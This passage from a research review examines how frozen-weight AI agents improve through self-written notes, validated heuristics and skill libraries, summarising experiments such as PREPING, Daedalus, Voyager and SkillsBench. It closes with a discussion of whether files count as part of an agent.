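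Agent 12 had a more damaging belief. It noted as "verified" that a jump lifted it by only about 0.02 metres, and later advised itself not to waste time trying to climb. The other twelve agents all recorded that combining a jump with a move gets them onto higher platforms. Agent 12 never climbed onto a higher platform in its thirty hours or in the tests.

An agent that believes jumping is useless will rarely jump, so it collects little evidence that it is wrong. The robot that never aims at the drawer has a similar problem, but it hasn't reached a conclusion about the drawer, whereas Agent 12 had written down a wrong conclusion and read it at the start of each new session.

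Other agents corrected their mistakes. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that it could not place the rock. It tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to reach the Spire in hour 2. In hour 7, agent 1 noticed that the simulation ran at about 62 steps per second, not the 600 in its notes, so it remeasured several other "verified" figures. In both cases the agent retested something it had no pressing need to retest. A habit of checking old notes would help, but every agent already had standard instructions to separate what it had tested from what it suspected, and agent 12 still marked a false claim as verified.

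The files also grew at a roughly steady rate. Agents rarely deleted anything, so a false entry was likely to stay unless the agent came across evidence against it.

### Did the notes change which goals came next?

The four tests cannot show whether greater competence led to new goals, because the researchers assigned the goals. The agents' histories contain some examples.

In hour 4, Agent 13 tried to throw a block through the hole in the ring, failed twice and gave up. Two hours later, it worked out a throw that landed blocks inside the ring as it lay on the ground. In hour 8, it decided to beat its record of two blocks, reused the earlier throw, and landed six inside the ring. This looks like the loop roboticists had in mind, in which mastering one goal leads the agent to set a harder one.

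Agent 1's work on mid-jump throws went further. In hour 6, it threw a cube while jumping and expected it to reach a height of about 26 units, but it reached 32.24. The agent suspected that the cube had inherited some of the jump's upward speed. If so, a throw made while falling should go lower than one made from standing. The falling throw reached 16.27 units, compared with 19.55 from standing. The simulator's code confirms the explanation:

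v(object) = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·v(body),

where s is the speed of the throw (at most 10), d its direction, u a unit vector pointing upwards and v(body) the agent's own velocity. The researchers had not known about the last term, which a coding model had added when it wrote the simulator.

In hour 7, the agent measured how the timing of a throw affected its height. After the next reset, it asked whether this effect would add to the height of a raised platform, so it built one and threw from there. It predicted about 54 units and got 62.03. The agent probably would not have asked this question without its notes from earlier sessions. Six of the thirteen agents made the same basic discovery.

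Later hours fit the loop less well. From hour 15 to hour 30, agent 9 mostly laid patterns on the ground, including a sundial, several stars and a series of constellations. It chose a different pattern each hour but used the same cubes, rock and ring. Agent 12 drew a figure in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions. It looked through the list of figures it had already made, then picked one that wasn't there, such as an anchor or a butterfly.

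Agent 12's notes affected its choice of goals by ruling out repeats, whereas Qwen3-4B tended to repeat finished exercises. But a list of finished figures doesn't measure ability, because an agent can complete one shape after another without getting any better at making them.

Agent 12 improved its methods a little, but the difficulty of its figures did not rise steadily with practice. In hour 22, it kept getting stuck among the cubes at their starting point, so it began throwing them clear before each build and kept doing this in later sessions. In hour 27, it chose to build an hourglass, partly because the narrow, symmetrical shape suited a rule it had developed for building reliably. Its competence influenced its goal here, but toward an easier figure. Three hours later, it trapped itself inside a fish it was making.

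These histories suggest that the competence an agent gains from its notes influences its next goal. But the agents' reasons come from their own text, and an agent might have attempted a harder version anyway. One could test this by deleting agent 13's notes on the ring, for example, and seeing whether it still chooses to try putting six blocks inside. The researchers deleted notes only before assigned tasks. Their experiments therefore show that notes affect competence, but the evidence that this competence affects the next goal comes from individual cases.

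### Practice with a purpose

Agent 9 could spend half its time on ground patterns because nobody had asked it to become good at anything. In *PREPING*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had a more practical aim, which was for an agent to prepare useful notes on unfamiliar software before its first user arrived. The agent could read the documentation and try the tools, but it had no examples of user requests.

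Their system, also called PREPING, uses one frozen model in several roles and keeps two separate memories. It repeats the following steps.

1. **Propose.** A proposer invents a task, such as finding and changing some records in an app. It reads the documentation and its own memory, which covers past tasks and what the system has found in the environment.
2. **Solve.** A solver attempts the task with the notes it has accumulated so far.
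3. **Validate.** A validator gives the attempt two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether the task was feasible and the other for whether the solver completed it.
4. **Update the proposer's memory.** Every outcome goes in, including the impossible tasks, so that the proposer can avoid repeating them.
5. **Update the solver's notes.** The system writes a lesson into these notes only if the task was feasible.

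In symbols, let M be the solver's notes, x the task, τ the record of the attempt and v the validator's verdict. Then

M(next) = U(M, x, τ, v) if v marks the task as feasible, and M(next) = M otherwise,

where U is the procedure that turns an attempt into a short piece of advice. The solver does not have to succeed for the system to store a lesson, because a failed attempt at a possible task can still be informative. A failed attempt at an impossible task is more likely to produce bad advice, since it may blame the failure on the wrong thing.

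Choi and colleagues ran 100 practice tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, then tested the notes on three benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code, BFCL v3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, and MCP-Universe uses real tool servers. ACE, in the last row, is an existing method that updates a playbook of advice. Here it updated the playbook while the agent worked through the test tasks.

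| Source of the notes | AppWorld | BFCL v3 | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 53.1 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| Documentation only | 54.7 | 34.3 | 32.8 |
| Random exploration | 54.7 | 46.1 | 33.1 |
| Exploration guided towards less-used tools | 55.6 | 43.9 | 34.6 |
| PREPING | 70.2 | 53.1 | 37.5 |
| ACE, updated during the test | 71.3 | 51.6 | 41.2 |

On AppWorld, guided exploration without tasks raised the average by 2.5 points, while PREPING raised it by 17.1. Self-set goals may not account for the whole difference, because PREPING also filters its experience. A further experiment separates the effects of goals and filtering on AppWorld's standard test tasks, of which the agent solved 69.6 per cent with no notes.

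| Notes on AppWorld's standard tasks | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No notes | 69.6 |
| Guided exploration, no tasks | 74.6 |
| Self-set tasks, no validator | 47.8 |
| Self-set tasks with a validator | 78.2 |
| Full PREPING | 83.7 |

Without the validator, an agent that practiced on self-set tasks did much worse than one with no notes, and worse than one that explored without tasks. The goals structured the agent's practice, but many were impossible, and the lessons from pursuing them later misled the solver. The benefit came from combining self-set goals with a check on which experiences were worth keeping.

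The contents of the proposer's memory affected both the variety and the feasibility of its tasks. With only the history of past tasks, the proposer used about 82 different tools, but a third of its tasks were infeasible. With only facts about the environment, the infeasible share fell to 5.3 per cent, but the proposer used just 42 tools. It kept to a narrow range of mostly feasible tasks, much as GPT-5 kept to its one potion. With both kinds of information, it used 87 tools and 16 per cent of its tasks were infeasible.

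The gain varied with the model. When GPT-5.1 filled all the roles, notes raised its score on the standard AppWorld tasks from 52.4 to only 57.7 per cent. PREPING's notes were no better than notes from exploration in some parts of MCP-Universe, such as web browsing.

### Advice that has to pass a test

PREPING checks whether a task was feasible, but not whether the resulting advice helps. *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026) adds that check by keeping a piece of advice (a "heuristic") only if the solver first fails a task and then succeeds three times in a row with the advice in its context.

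In each practice session, an explorer model generates a task, writes the conditions for success, and completes the task to confirm it is possible. A smaller model, the solver, then attempts it, and a separate judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. After each failure, another model writes or revises a heuristic, and the solver tries again from a fresh start. The model that writes the heuristic does not receive information about which conditions the solver missed, which makes it harder to write advice that fits only this task.

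The outcome also sets the difficulty of the next task. The explorer makes the task harder if the solver succeeds three times without failing, and easier if the solver fails eight times in total. The explorer can revise a task up to five times, and the system turns the history of revisions into guidelines for later sessions. These adjustments concentrate practice on tasks that the solver fails at first but can learn to do. GoalGAN's middle range of feasibility scores serves a similar purpose.

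Three successes in a row sounds demanding, but the solver gets many chances. Suppose it succeeds at some task half the time, whatever advice it reads. After its first failure, the chance of three straight successes before the next failure is 0.5³ = 0.125. It has up to seven such chances before its eighth failure, so useless advice passes with probability

1 − (1 − 0.125)⁷ ≈ 0.61.

If the solver succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 0.17. A rule that required just one success would accept useless advice with a probability of 0.99 in the first case and 0.92 in the second. The three-success rule is therefore an improvement, but it still accepts some useless advice, especially for tasks the solver can often do anyway.

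Edy and colleagues found results consistent with this when they reran the solver three times on each of 81 accepted tasks, with and without the heuristic. The solver succeeded in 66.7 per cent of attempts without the heuristic and 77.0 per cent with it. The gain is probably real, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 18.5 percentage points, but on average the solver could already do these tasks two times out of three.

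After the last session, a model merges the accepted heuristics into one set of notes, which the agent reads at the start of every test task. The benchmarks were AppWorld, the retail part of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and the operations part of AutomationBench, which covers office workflows. The solver was GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld and τ²-bench, and GPT-5.6 Luna on AutomationBench.

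| Benchmark | Success without notes (%) | Success with Daedalus (%) | Gain in points | Tasks solved in all five runs, without and with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 44.3 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 14.9 and 32.1 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 57.5 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 and 37.5 |
| AutomationBench, operations | 31.7 | 36.0 | 4.3 | 12.9 and 21.4 |

The gains on AppWorld and τ²-bench are much larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on AutomationBench is not, because the reported standard errors combine to about 3.5 points. The five test runs on each benchmark all used the same notes, so they don't show how much the results would change if the system practised again from scratch.

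Edy and colleagues also tested PREPING, with different models from those Choi and colleagues used. It raised the success rate on AppWorld from 44.3 to 56.0 per cent. This result from a separate team supports the finding that practice on self-set tasks can produce helpful notes.

### How stored notes go wrong

Two established memory methods made the agent worse on AutomationBench, even though they learned from real training tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 31.7 to 26.3 per cent with notes from ACE. It fell to 19.1 per cent with notes from ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from both successes and failures. The drop with ACE could be noise, but the drop with ReasoningBank is too large to be noise.

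Neither method tests whether its advice helps, but this can be at most part of the explanation. ExpeL compares successful and failed attempts but does not test its advice in this way either, and it achieved the best result on this benchmark, 42.6 per cent. ACE's notes helped a great deal on AppWorld and τ²-bench, so the same procedure can produce good notes in one environment and poor ones in another. Edy and colleagues rebuilt both methods on their own software. Their version of ACE received no signal of success and could only add entries to its playbook, so the original methods might do better in other configurations.

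Notes from exploration alone also lowered success on AppWorld, from 44.3 to 35.7 per cent when they came from a single long exploration and to 38.7 per cent when they came from 90 shorter ones. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, exploration helped slightly on AppWorld and much more on BFCL v3, where it raised the average by 10 to 12 points. The value of exploring without tasks therefore seems to depend on the environment. The two teams also used different models and note-writing procedures, which may explain why their results on AppWorld differ.

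Most of Daedalus's improvement came when a solver attempted the explorer's tasks and the system wrote notes from those attempts, which raised success to 54.5 per cent. Testing the heuristics added another 4.5 points, only moderately more than the uncertainty in the comparison. Most of the useful information seems to have come from attempting specific tasks and sometimes failing.

Even advice that has passed its test can get worse after it is stored. On AppWorld, five practice sessions produced more than half of the eventual gain, and 90 sessions produced the best result. By 140 sessions, success had fallen to 53.7 per cent. The losses were concentrated in a few kinds of task, such as managing a list of friends in a payment app, where success dropped from 69.3 to 36.0 per cent, below the 42.7 per cent the agent achieved with no notes.

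Edy and colleagues traced the problem to the merging step, which changed only a few words in each case. Because of a rule in the earlier notes, the agent had read every page of a list. A model narrowed that rule when it merged the larger collection, and the agent then stopped after one page of friends or playlists. A different merging procedure turned advice about public playlists into advice about all playlists, so the agent missed the private ones.

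The agent did worse with unmerged notes, succeeding in about 50 per cent of attempts when it read all the separate heuristics, compared with 60.2 per cent when it read the merged version. When it retrieved five merged heuristics at each step, it succeeded in between 51.7 and 54.3 per cent of attempts, and choosing the five at random worked about as well as searching for relevant ones. The merged notes came to only about 3,100 tokens, so the agent could read them all at once. An agent that adds to its notes for months will eventually have to select or compress them, and either can remove the words that made the advice correct.

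### A purpose chosen and a purpose given

The island agents chose their own overall goals. They could switch from climbing to juggling, or give up both and draw pictures. In PREPING and Daedalus, models invented the individual tasks, but the researchers had fixed the overall goal, which was to make an agent more competent at future work.

| | Island agents | PREPING | Daedalus |
|---|---|---|---|
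| Purpose of the activity | The agent's choice | Useful notes | Useful notes |
| Who sets each goal | The agent | The proposer | The explorer |
| Who checks success | The agent | The validator | The judge |
| What goes into the notes | Whatever the agent writes | Lessons from feasible tasks | Advice followed by three straight successes |
| Does practice draw on earlier notes? | Yes | Yes | Only on the heuristic for the current task |
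| Do results affect later goals? | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, mainly through difficulty |

The sizes of the gains cannot be compared, because the environments, models and tests all differ, but the two approaches also produce different kinds of knowledge. Designed practice is efficient because it aims at realistic tasks and discards what does not serve them. However, a proposer looking for likely requests would have little reason to ask what happens when an agent throws a cube while falling. The island agents found a feature of their world that its makers did not know about, but they also spent many hours on activities that taught them almost nothing.

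PREPING's design comes closest to a closed loop. Its solver reads a growing set of notes, and its proposer's input includes which tasks the solver has completed or failed. For BFCL v3, the proposer is also instructed to generate tasks that go beyond the ones already solved. As the solver improves, the goals can change too, while the weights stay frozen.

In Daedalus, the solver starts every session without the heuristics from earlier sessions, which the system merges only after the last session. The explorer therefore keeps adjusting the difficulty to a solver that has not improved since the first session. Edy and colleagues also tried to continue the process after deployment by alternating practice with reflection on real tasks, but these preliminary attempts did not produce consistent gains.

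## What changes when the agent builds a skill library?

A skill library is a store of reusable programs or written procedures that an agent can retrieve and apply. An agent that keeps written notes has to work out how to apply them each time, but with a skill library it can save a whole procedure, such as a program that throws a cube in mid-jump, and run it again when needed. New entries can build on old ones, so an agent might become steadily more capable while its weights stay frozen. Some libraries have helped agents considerably, while others have filled up with entries that the agent rarely reused.

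### Voyager, an early example

The first well-known agent with a skill library was Voyager, introduced in *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). It played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and turn them into better and better tools. Voyager was built on an early version of GPT-4, so its scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. It received a text description of its surroundings and possessions, and acted by writing short programs that called ready-made functions for actions such as mining a block or crafting an item. It repeated five steps.

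1. **Propose.** GPT-4 reads the agent's current state and its lists of completed and failed tasks, then suggests the next task.
2. **Retrieve.** The system finds the five stored programs that seem most relevant and adds them to the prompt.
3. **Write.** GPT-4 writes a program for the task and runs it in the game.
4. **Check.** A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests a correction. The agent gets up to four attempts.
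5. **Store.** A successful program goes into the library. An unsuccessful task goes on the list of failures, and the agent may try it again later.

GPT-3.5 writes a short description of each stored program, and the system turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a new task, the system retrieves the programs whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of the task's plan. In a test of 309 retrievals, the top five results included the right program 96.5 per cent of the time.

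One of the programs that Wang and colleagues print, smeltFiveRawIron, shows how a new skill can use an old one. Smelting iron requires a furnace, so the program checks whether the agent has one and, if not, calls another program, craftFurnace. That program was presumably already in the library, since it is not one of the ready-made functions. If so, GPT-4 had earlier proposed crafting a furnace and written a program to do it, and the system had stored the program after the checker found a furnace in the agent's inventory. When the agent came to smelt iron, GPT-4 could call that program instead of working out how to make a furnace again.

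The example also shows why reuse is difficult. Under the prompt's instructions, programs should be general and assume little about what the agent is carrying, but this one smelts exactly five pieces of iron and assumes the agent has coal. Three of the five programs Wang and colleagues print have a fixed quantity in their names. An agent that needed three fish would have to adapt the program that catches five.

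Errors can also spread through a library. If 90 per cent of the stored programs work and their failures are independent, a new program that calls five of them has only about a 59 per cent chance of working (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), even if its own code is correct. It is therefore important to check programs before storing them. Voyager discovered 73 per cent fewer items without its checker, although this drop also reflects losing the checker's suggestions and its signal to move on to another task.

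### With and without the library

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. Those agents lacked the skill library and several other parts of Voyager, so a version of Voyager without the library is a fairer comparison. The table gives the average number of rounds in successful runs, with the number of successes out of three in brackets.

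| Task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| First wooden tool | 6 (3) | 7 (3) |
| First stone tool | 11 (3) | 9 (3) |
| First iron tool | 21 (3) | 29 (3) |
| First diamond tool | 102 (1) | None within 160 rounds (0) |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) |
| New world: compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) |

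In the first four tasks, the agent started with an empty library. The library made little difference on the wooden and stone tool tasks, as one would expect when it held few programs. For the other four tasks, which were unfamiliar, the researchers moved the agent to a new world and took away its possessions but let it keep the library it had built.

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts in the new world with the library and in 11 without it, so the library mainly made the agent faster, reducing the average number of rounds from about 30 to 19. The samples are small, but the benefit carried over to the new world and did not depend on a long context, so it counts as lasting learning. The library also helped AutoGPT, a different agent running on the same model, which succeeded in four of 12 attempts with the library and none without it.

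### A program and the definition of a skill

A Voyager program matches only part of the formal definition of a skill. It is a simple policy, since it chooses actions based on the state of the game, and its description serves roughly as the goal embedding z_g. But the library does not store a goal-achievement function R_g, so the agent still depends on the frozen model to determine whether it has reached a goal. The checker makes this judgment before a program enters the library, using GPT-4's general ability to recognize whether a task is complete.

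The checker also limited which goals the agent could set. It could check what the agent was carrying but not what a structure looked like, so the prompt instructed GPT-4 to avoid tasks that involved placing, building, planting or trading. Voyager built a house when people, rather than the checker, judged the results.

In the closed loop, the library stores the skills the agent gains through practice, and the task proposer sets new goals based on what the agent seems able to do. The proposer's prompt doesn't list the stored programs, so GPT-4 has to infer the agent's abilities from its past tasks and possessions. An agent that has just made an iron pickaxe may get a harder task because it owns the pickaxe, whether or not it has a program for making another. This development is partly in the world rather than in the agent's skills, as with the wall that gets a roof the next day.

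Replacing the proposer with a random choice among 101 items reduced the number of items discovered by 93 per cent. Random goals are often impossible because Minecraft items have to be obtained in a fairly strict order. Making a diamond tool, for example, requires an iron pickaxe. The result shows that a sensible order matters a great deal, but not how much of that order came from tracking the agent's competence, because GPT-4 already knew a lot about Minecraft from its training.

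Voyager also did not choose its overall purpose, because the researchers wrote in GPT-4's prompt that the ultimate goal was to "discover as many diverse things as possible". In SkillWeaver, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, agents similarly discover and refine skills on websites.

### Twenty thousand lemmas

An agent can improve after it gets a skill library even if it never reuses anything in it. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two mathematics systems with reported gains in accuracy. LEGO-Prover writes proofs in Isabelle, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It stores lemmas, small results that can be used in larger proofs. TroVE writes Python programs to solve word problems and stores helper functions.

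LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas. In the published logs of its successful attempts, 1,233 of them appeared in the prompt, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched only for lemma names, to allow for small changes, they found six that the system had reused, once each.

TroVE's final libraries held only 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, two of them contributed to correct answers on later problems. A test for perfect squares did so once and a test for prime numbers did so twice. In the experiment by Nachkov and colleagues, Qwen3-4B wrote both kinds of program for itself, so even a small model gains little by looking them up in a library.

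Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest other reasons for the higher accuracy. LEGO-Prover retries lemmas it failed to prove, and TroVE generates 15 solutions to each problem and picks the most common answer. To test this, they ran TroVE without retrieval but kept the 15 solutions. Accuracy rose in three of the four subject areas they tested, significantly in two. They also gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, so nothing could carry over, and it solved only one fewer problem. However, this test used just 12 problems, which left the original version few opportunities for reuse.

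A lemma could also help without being copied, by giving the model a useful pattern. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) tested for this in LEGO-Prover by measuring how closely solutions resembled the lemmas in their prompts. As the threshold for resemblance rose, the evidence that any lemma had helped with more than one problem disappeared, but 30 to 40 per cent of the problems still had a solution that resembled a retrieved lemma. The system may therefore have produced lemmas that each suited one problem and were of little use for others.

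Libraries could still work despite these results. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the word problems had little in common beyond operations that Python's standard libraries already cover. In Minecraft, by contrast, many tasks need the same wood, tools and furnace. But Wang and colleagues did not report how often new programs called old ones, and the retrieved programs may also have helped GPT-4 as examples of working code.

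### Skills written before the task

Many recent agents use skills in a format that Anthropic introduced in 2025. Each skill is a folder that contains a file of instructions and may also contain scripts and reference material. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a short description, then decides whether to open the rest. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, using programs to mark the results.

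Skills curated by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent across 18 combinations of model and scaffold. In one task, agents had to use river measurements to identify places at risk of flooding. Their pass rate rose from 1.9 to 68.5 per cent when they had a skill that specified which statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses.

Li and colleagues then tested whether agents could write equally useful skills for themselves. In the first session, an agent received the task, its files, and a skill from Anthropic on how to write skills. They instructed it to write skills for this type of task and told it, "Do not solve the task directly." In the second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills. It couldn't see the first agent's reasoning, so any help had to come from the skills.

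| Scaffold and model | No skills (%) | Self-written skills (%) | Curated skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In an earlier version of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points on average, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

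Some of the individual runs support this caution. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so bad advice in them cannot explain a loss of 11 points. Missing runs, if counted as failures, could account for up to 3 points of the loss for Gemini CLI and about 1 point for each of the other scaffolds. The rest of the gap for Codex and Gemini CLI is hard to explain, especially because the researchers picked runs with extreme results, which may not be typical.

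With Claude Code, the two sessions ran one after the other in the same working environment. In one run, the first agent produced a correct 3D file as an experiment but was still writing the skill when the log ended, so the second agent never submitted anything. The two-session arrangement caused this failure, since the first agent could clearly do the task.

Other skills were wrong. One presented as fact that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the second agent ran its script without questioning it and reported a mass a thousand times too small or too large. The curated skill warned against this assumption. However, the example is less clear-cut because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the marking program to accept the millimetre interpretation too.

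The clearest success was not much more encouraging, because the skill gave the second agent the answer to one task but little it could use on another. The skill was for repairing a web page, and in it the first agent had listed the exact components at fault and the identifiers that the marking program would check.

The two-session design did not require the first agent to test its skill, whereas Voyager stored a program only after running it. The first agent had to guess which instructions a fresh agent would need, without seeing one use them.

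### Revising a skill after watching it fail

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) got much better results from the same type of skill by adding repeated tests. Their system starts with a generic skill for a task. A meta agent watches other agents attempt training tasks with the skill and works out why they fail. It then writes one or two revised versions, predicts what each change will achieve, and states what result would prove the prediction wrong. The system scores each version on a validation set. A separate reviewer, which cannot see the meta agent's reasoning, rejects versions that make no real change or that agents never open. The process continues until the meta agent stops or reaches its limit, normally four revised versions.

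In one task, agents had to export the parts of a 3D scene. In a test run, all 60 individual parts were correct, but a file combining several of them failed. The meta agent traced the failure to how the program had grouped the parts and converted their coordinates. It added an export script and a rule about grouping to the skill. Agents failed every test attempt with the original skill and succeeded in all five with the revised one.

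The table shows pass rates on 83 SkillsBench tasks. All the results use the Codex scaffold and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. SkillCreator writes a skill using an adapted version of Anthropic's guide, and SkillEvolver revises a skill over two rounds.

| Source of the skills | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| No skills | 45.5 |
| Self-written within the test attempt | 42.9 |
| SkillCreator | 48.0 |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5 |
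| Skill∞, original revision procedure | 55.9 |
| Human-curated | 56.4 |
| Skill∞, improved revision procedure | 60.7 |

Here, too, skills that an agent wrote for immediate use did not help, though they lowered performance by only 2.6 points. Methods that revised skills based on observed use did much better.

For the last row, Tao and colleagues also had the meta agent revise its own procedure, which is itself a skill. The original procedure allowed the agent to accept a revision that only equalled the previous score. The agent rewrote the rule to require evidence that such a revision made progress on the failure it was meant to fix. The share of tied revisions that it selected then fell from 83 to 54 per cent. A stricter rule reduces the risk of keeping a change that did nothing, a problem that also affected Daedalus's test of three straight successes.

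The lead over human-curated skills is only about 18 attempts out of 415, with five attempts at each of 83 tasks. It persisted with another model (5.3 points) and with another scaffold (3.6 points). But the comparison is uneven, because people wrote the curated skills independently of the benchmark, while Skill∞ optimised a separate skill for each benchmark task. Its instructions also allowed the meta agent to read the tests and reference solutions of the training tasks.

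Human-curated skills also remained better in some fields. In natural science, agents passed 67.1 per cent of attempts with them and 57.1 per cent with Skill∞. One possible reason is that repeated testing can reveal a faulty procedure but may not supply a specialist convention that the agent has never encountered. In mathematics, Skill∞ did better, with 92.0 per cent against 40.0 per cent, although there were only five tasks.

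MUSE-Autoskill and SkillOS also report gains. SkillOS trains the model that manages the library but keeps the model that carries out the tasks frozen.

### Testing skills for self-set goals

How a system tests its skills seems to explain much of the difference in results, but it matters what the test measures. Isabelle confirmed that LEGO-Prover's lemmas were correct, but a correct lemma may not be useful for the next theorem, and the system almost never reused them. Skill∞ tests whether a skill improves an agent's score and whether the agent opens the skill.

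| System | Who sets the tasks | What the system tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | The agent, for a purpose set by researchers | Whether the program completed its task | About a third fewer rounds on new tasks |
| LEGO-Prover | Researchers | Whether the lemma is correct | One lemma reused word for word |
| TroVE | Researchers | Which answer is most common | Three reuses in 3,201 questions |
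| Self-written skills in SkillsBench | Researchers | No test required | 8.1 to 11.5 points below no skills |
| Skill∞ | Researchers | Whether the skill raises scores | 15.2 points above no skills |

The systems differ in their models, tasks and budgets, so the comparison is not controlled. Skill∞ also had training tasks that the agents in SkillsBench did not.

Of the five systems in the table, only Voyager set its own tasks. Researchers who supply a task can also supply a way to check the result, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where a program can do this reliably. An agent that invents its own goals must also find a way to test its skills. Voyager kept to goals whose success it could usually check from its inventory. The island agent that laid out constellations in cubes had no comparable test. It could have saved a program for drawing a constellation, but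 there would have been no reliable basis for adding that program to a library limited to tested skills.

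## If the learning is stored in files, has the agent learned?

When researchers erased Agent 2's notes on making cubes, its tower count fell from six to two, although its weights had not changed. If the files are part of the agent along with the model, the researchers removed something it had learned. Otherwise, they changed something in its surroundings, much as if they had taken away a tool.

### One equation, three boundaries

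Let θ be the weights, M the contents of the files, and o everything else the model reads, including its latest observation. The probability that the system takes action a is

π(a | o, M, θ) = π_θ(a | o, M) = π_(θ,M)(a | o).

The three expressions are equal by definition. They differ only in which terms are written as part of the policy, in the subscript, and which are written as input, to the right of the bar.

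In the middle expression, the agent is the model. Writing a note changes M, which the model reads just as it reads the position of a cube, but the policy π_θ stays the same. In the last expression, the agent includes its files, so a new note gives it a new policy. When the agent writes down its recipe and fills the flask at once the next day, a fixed policy has received a better input if the agent is only the model, whereas the agent has acquired a better policy if it includes the files. No experiment could distinguish these descriptions, because each action has the same probability under both.

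The first expression moves the boundary inwards, so that the agent is only the program that runs the network, and the weights are one more input that it reads from a disk. Even the robot that practises pushing its block then has a fixed policy. Few people would draw the boundary there, but it is mathematically valid, so anyone who draws it at the weights needs a reason other than the mathematics.

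Researchers draw the boundary of the agent in different places. *Is this machine playing?* defines "agent" as the complete deployed system, including its memory files. Edy and colleagues, who developed Daedalus, use "base agent" for a model that receives notes in its context.

Whether an agent counted as "autotelic" depended on where its boundary was drawn even before anyone applied the word to language models. In the Agent57 example from Colas and colleagues, the algorithm "becomes autotelic" when the boundary is redrawn, with no change to its code. If any boundary were acceptable, one could also include the experimenter, and every agent with assigned tasks would then set its own goals. A useful boundary therefore needs some test of what belongs inside it.

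### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that if we would call a process cognitive when it happened inside a person's head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside. In their example, Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the same address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

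Clark and Chalmers then imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but has written 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs, although nothing inside their heads differs. The edited and unedited versions of Agent 2 are a close real-world parallel. They have the same weights but different files and different numbers of towers.

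Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, resembles a frozen model more closely. He cannot form new memories and hunts for his wife's killer using notes, annotated photographs and tattoos. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark argues that these can count as additions to Leonard's long-term knowledge if they meet a few conditions. He and Chalmers had identified four features of Otto's notebook that make it a clear case.

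One condition is that Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant. The island agents meet this condition more fully than Otto does, because the scaffold puts their whole file of facts and techniques into the prompt at the start of every session. The self-written skills in SkillsBench often fail it because agents left them unopened, more like a book in a home library, which Clark says would not count.

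The information must also be easy to retrieve. Clark and Chalmers accept a slow connection to memory, but they would hesitate to credit someone with a belief if she struggled to retrieve it and often failed. Notes that fit in the prompt avoid this problem. Larger collections may not, since searching for relevant advice worked no better than choosing it at random in the Daedalus experiments.

Otto also trusts what he reads in the notebook automatically. For thirty hours, agent 12 trusted its note about jumping, whereas agent 9 retested its own note that it could not place the rock. Occasional checking still meets Clark's condition, which is only that the person not usually scrutinise the information. But the trust that makes a file part of the agent also makes a false note so harmful. An agent that verified every note before using it would be safer, but by this test its notes would be less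 a part of it.

The last feature, which Clark and Chalmers call arguable, is that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason. Nobody knows whether a language model consciously endorses anything, but the island agents did at least write their own notes after trying things out. They did not write the file that described them as curious and easily bored, which included an instruction not to modify it. The notes from Daedalus fail this condition too, because a different model wrote them.

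The past-endorsement condition also presupposes that the writer and the reader are the same agent. Otto has the same body throughout, but apart from the files, an island agent's sessions share only weights, a scaffold and a starting world, all of which the other twelve agents had too. We therefore have to decide that two sessions belong to the same agent before we can apply the condition.

That problem suggests an argument for counting the files as part of the agent. They were the only lasting difference between the thirteen agents, so without them it is hard to say in what sense agent 9 learned to reach the Spire and agent 12 did not. Clark and Chalmers make a similar claim about Otto, whose notebook they consider central to his identity as a cognitive agent. A critic could reply that we can tell identical twins apart by their addresses without treating their houses as parts of them.

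### Connected to the agent or part of it

Adams and Aizawa make this kind of objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They begin with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. For example, the neurons that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle but are not part of it.

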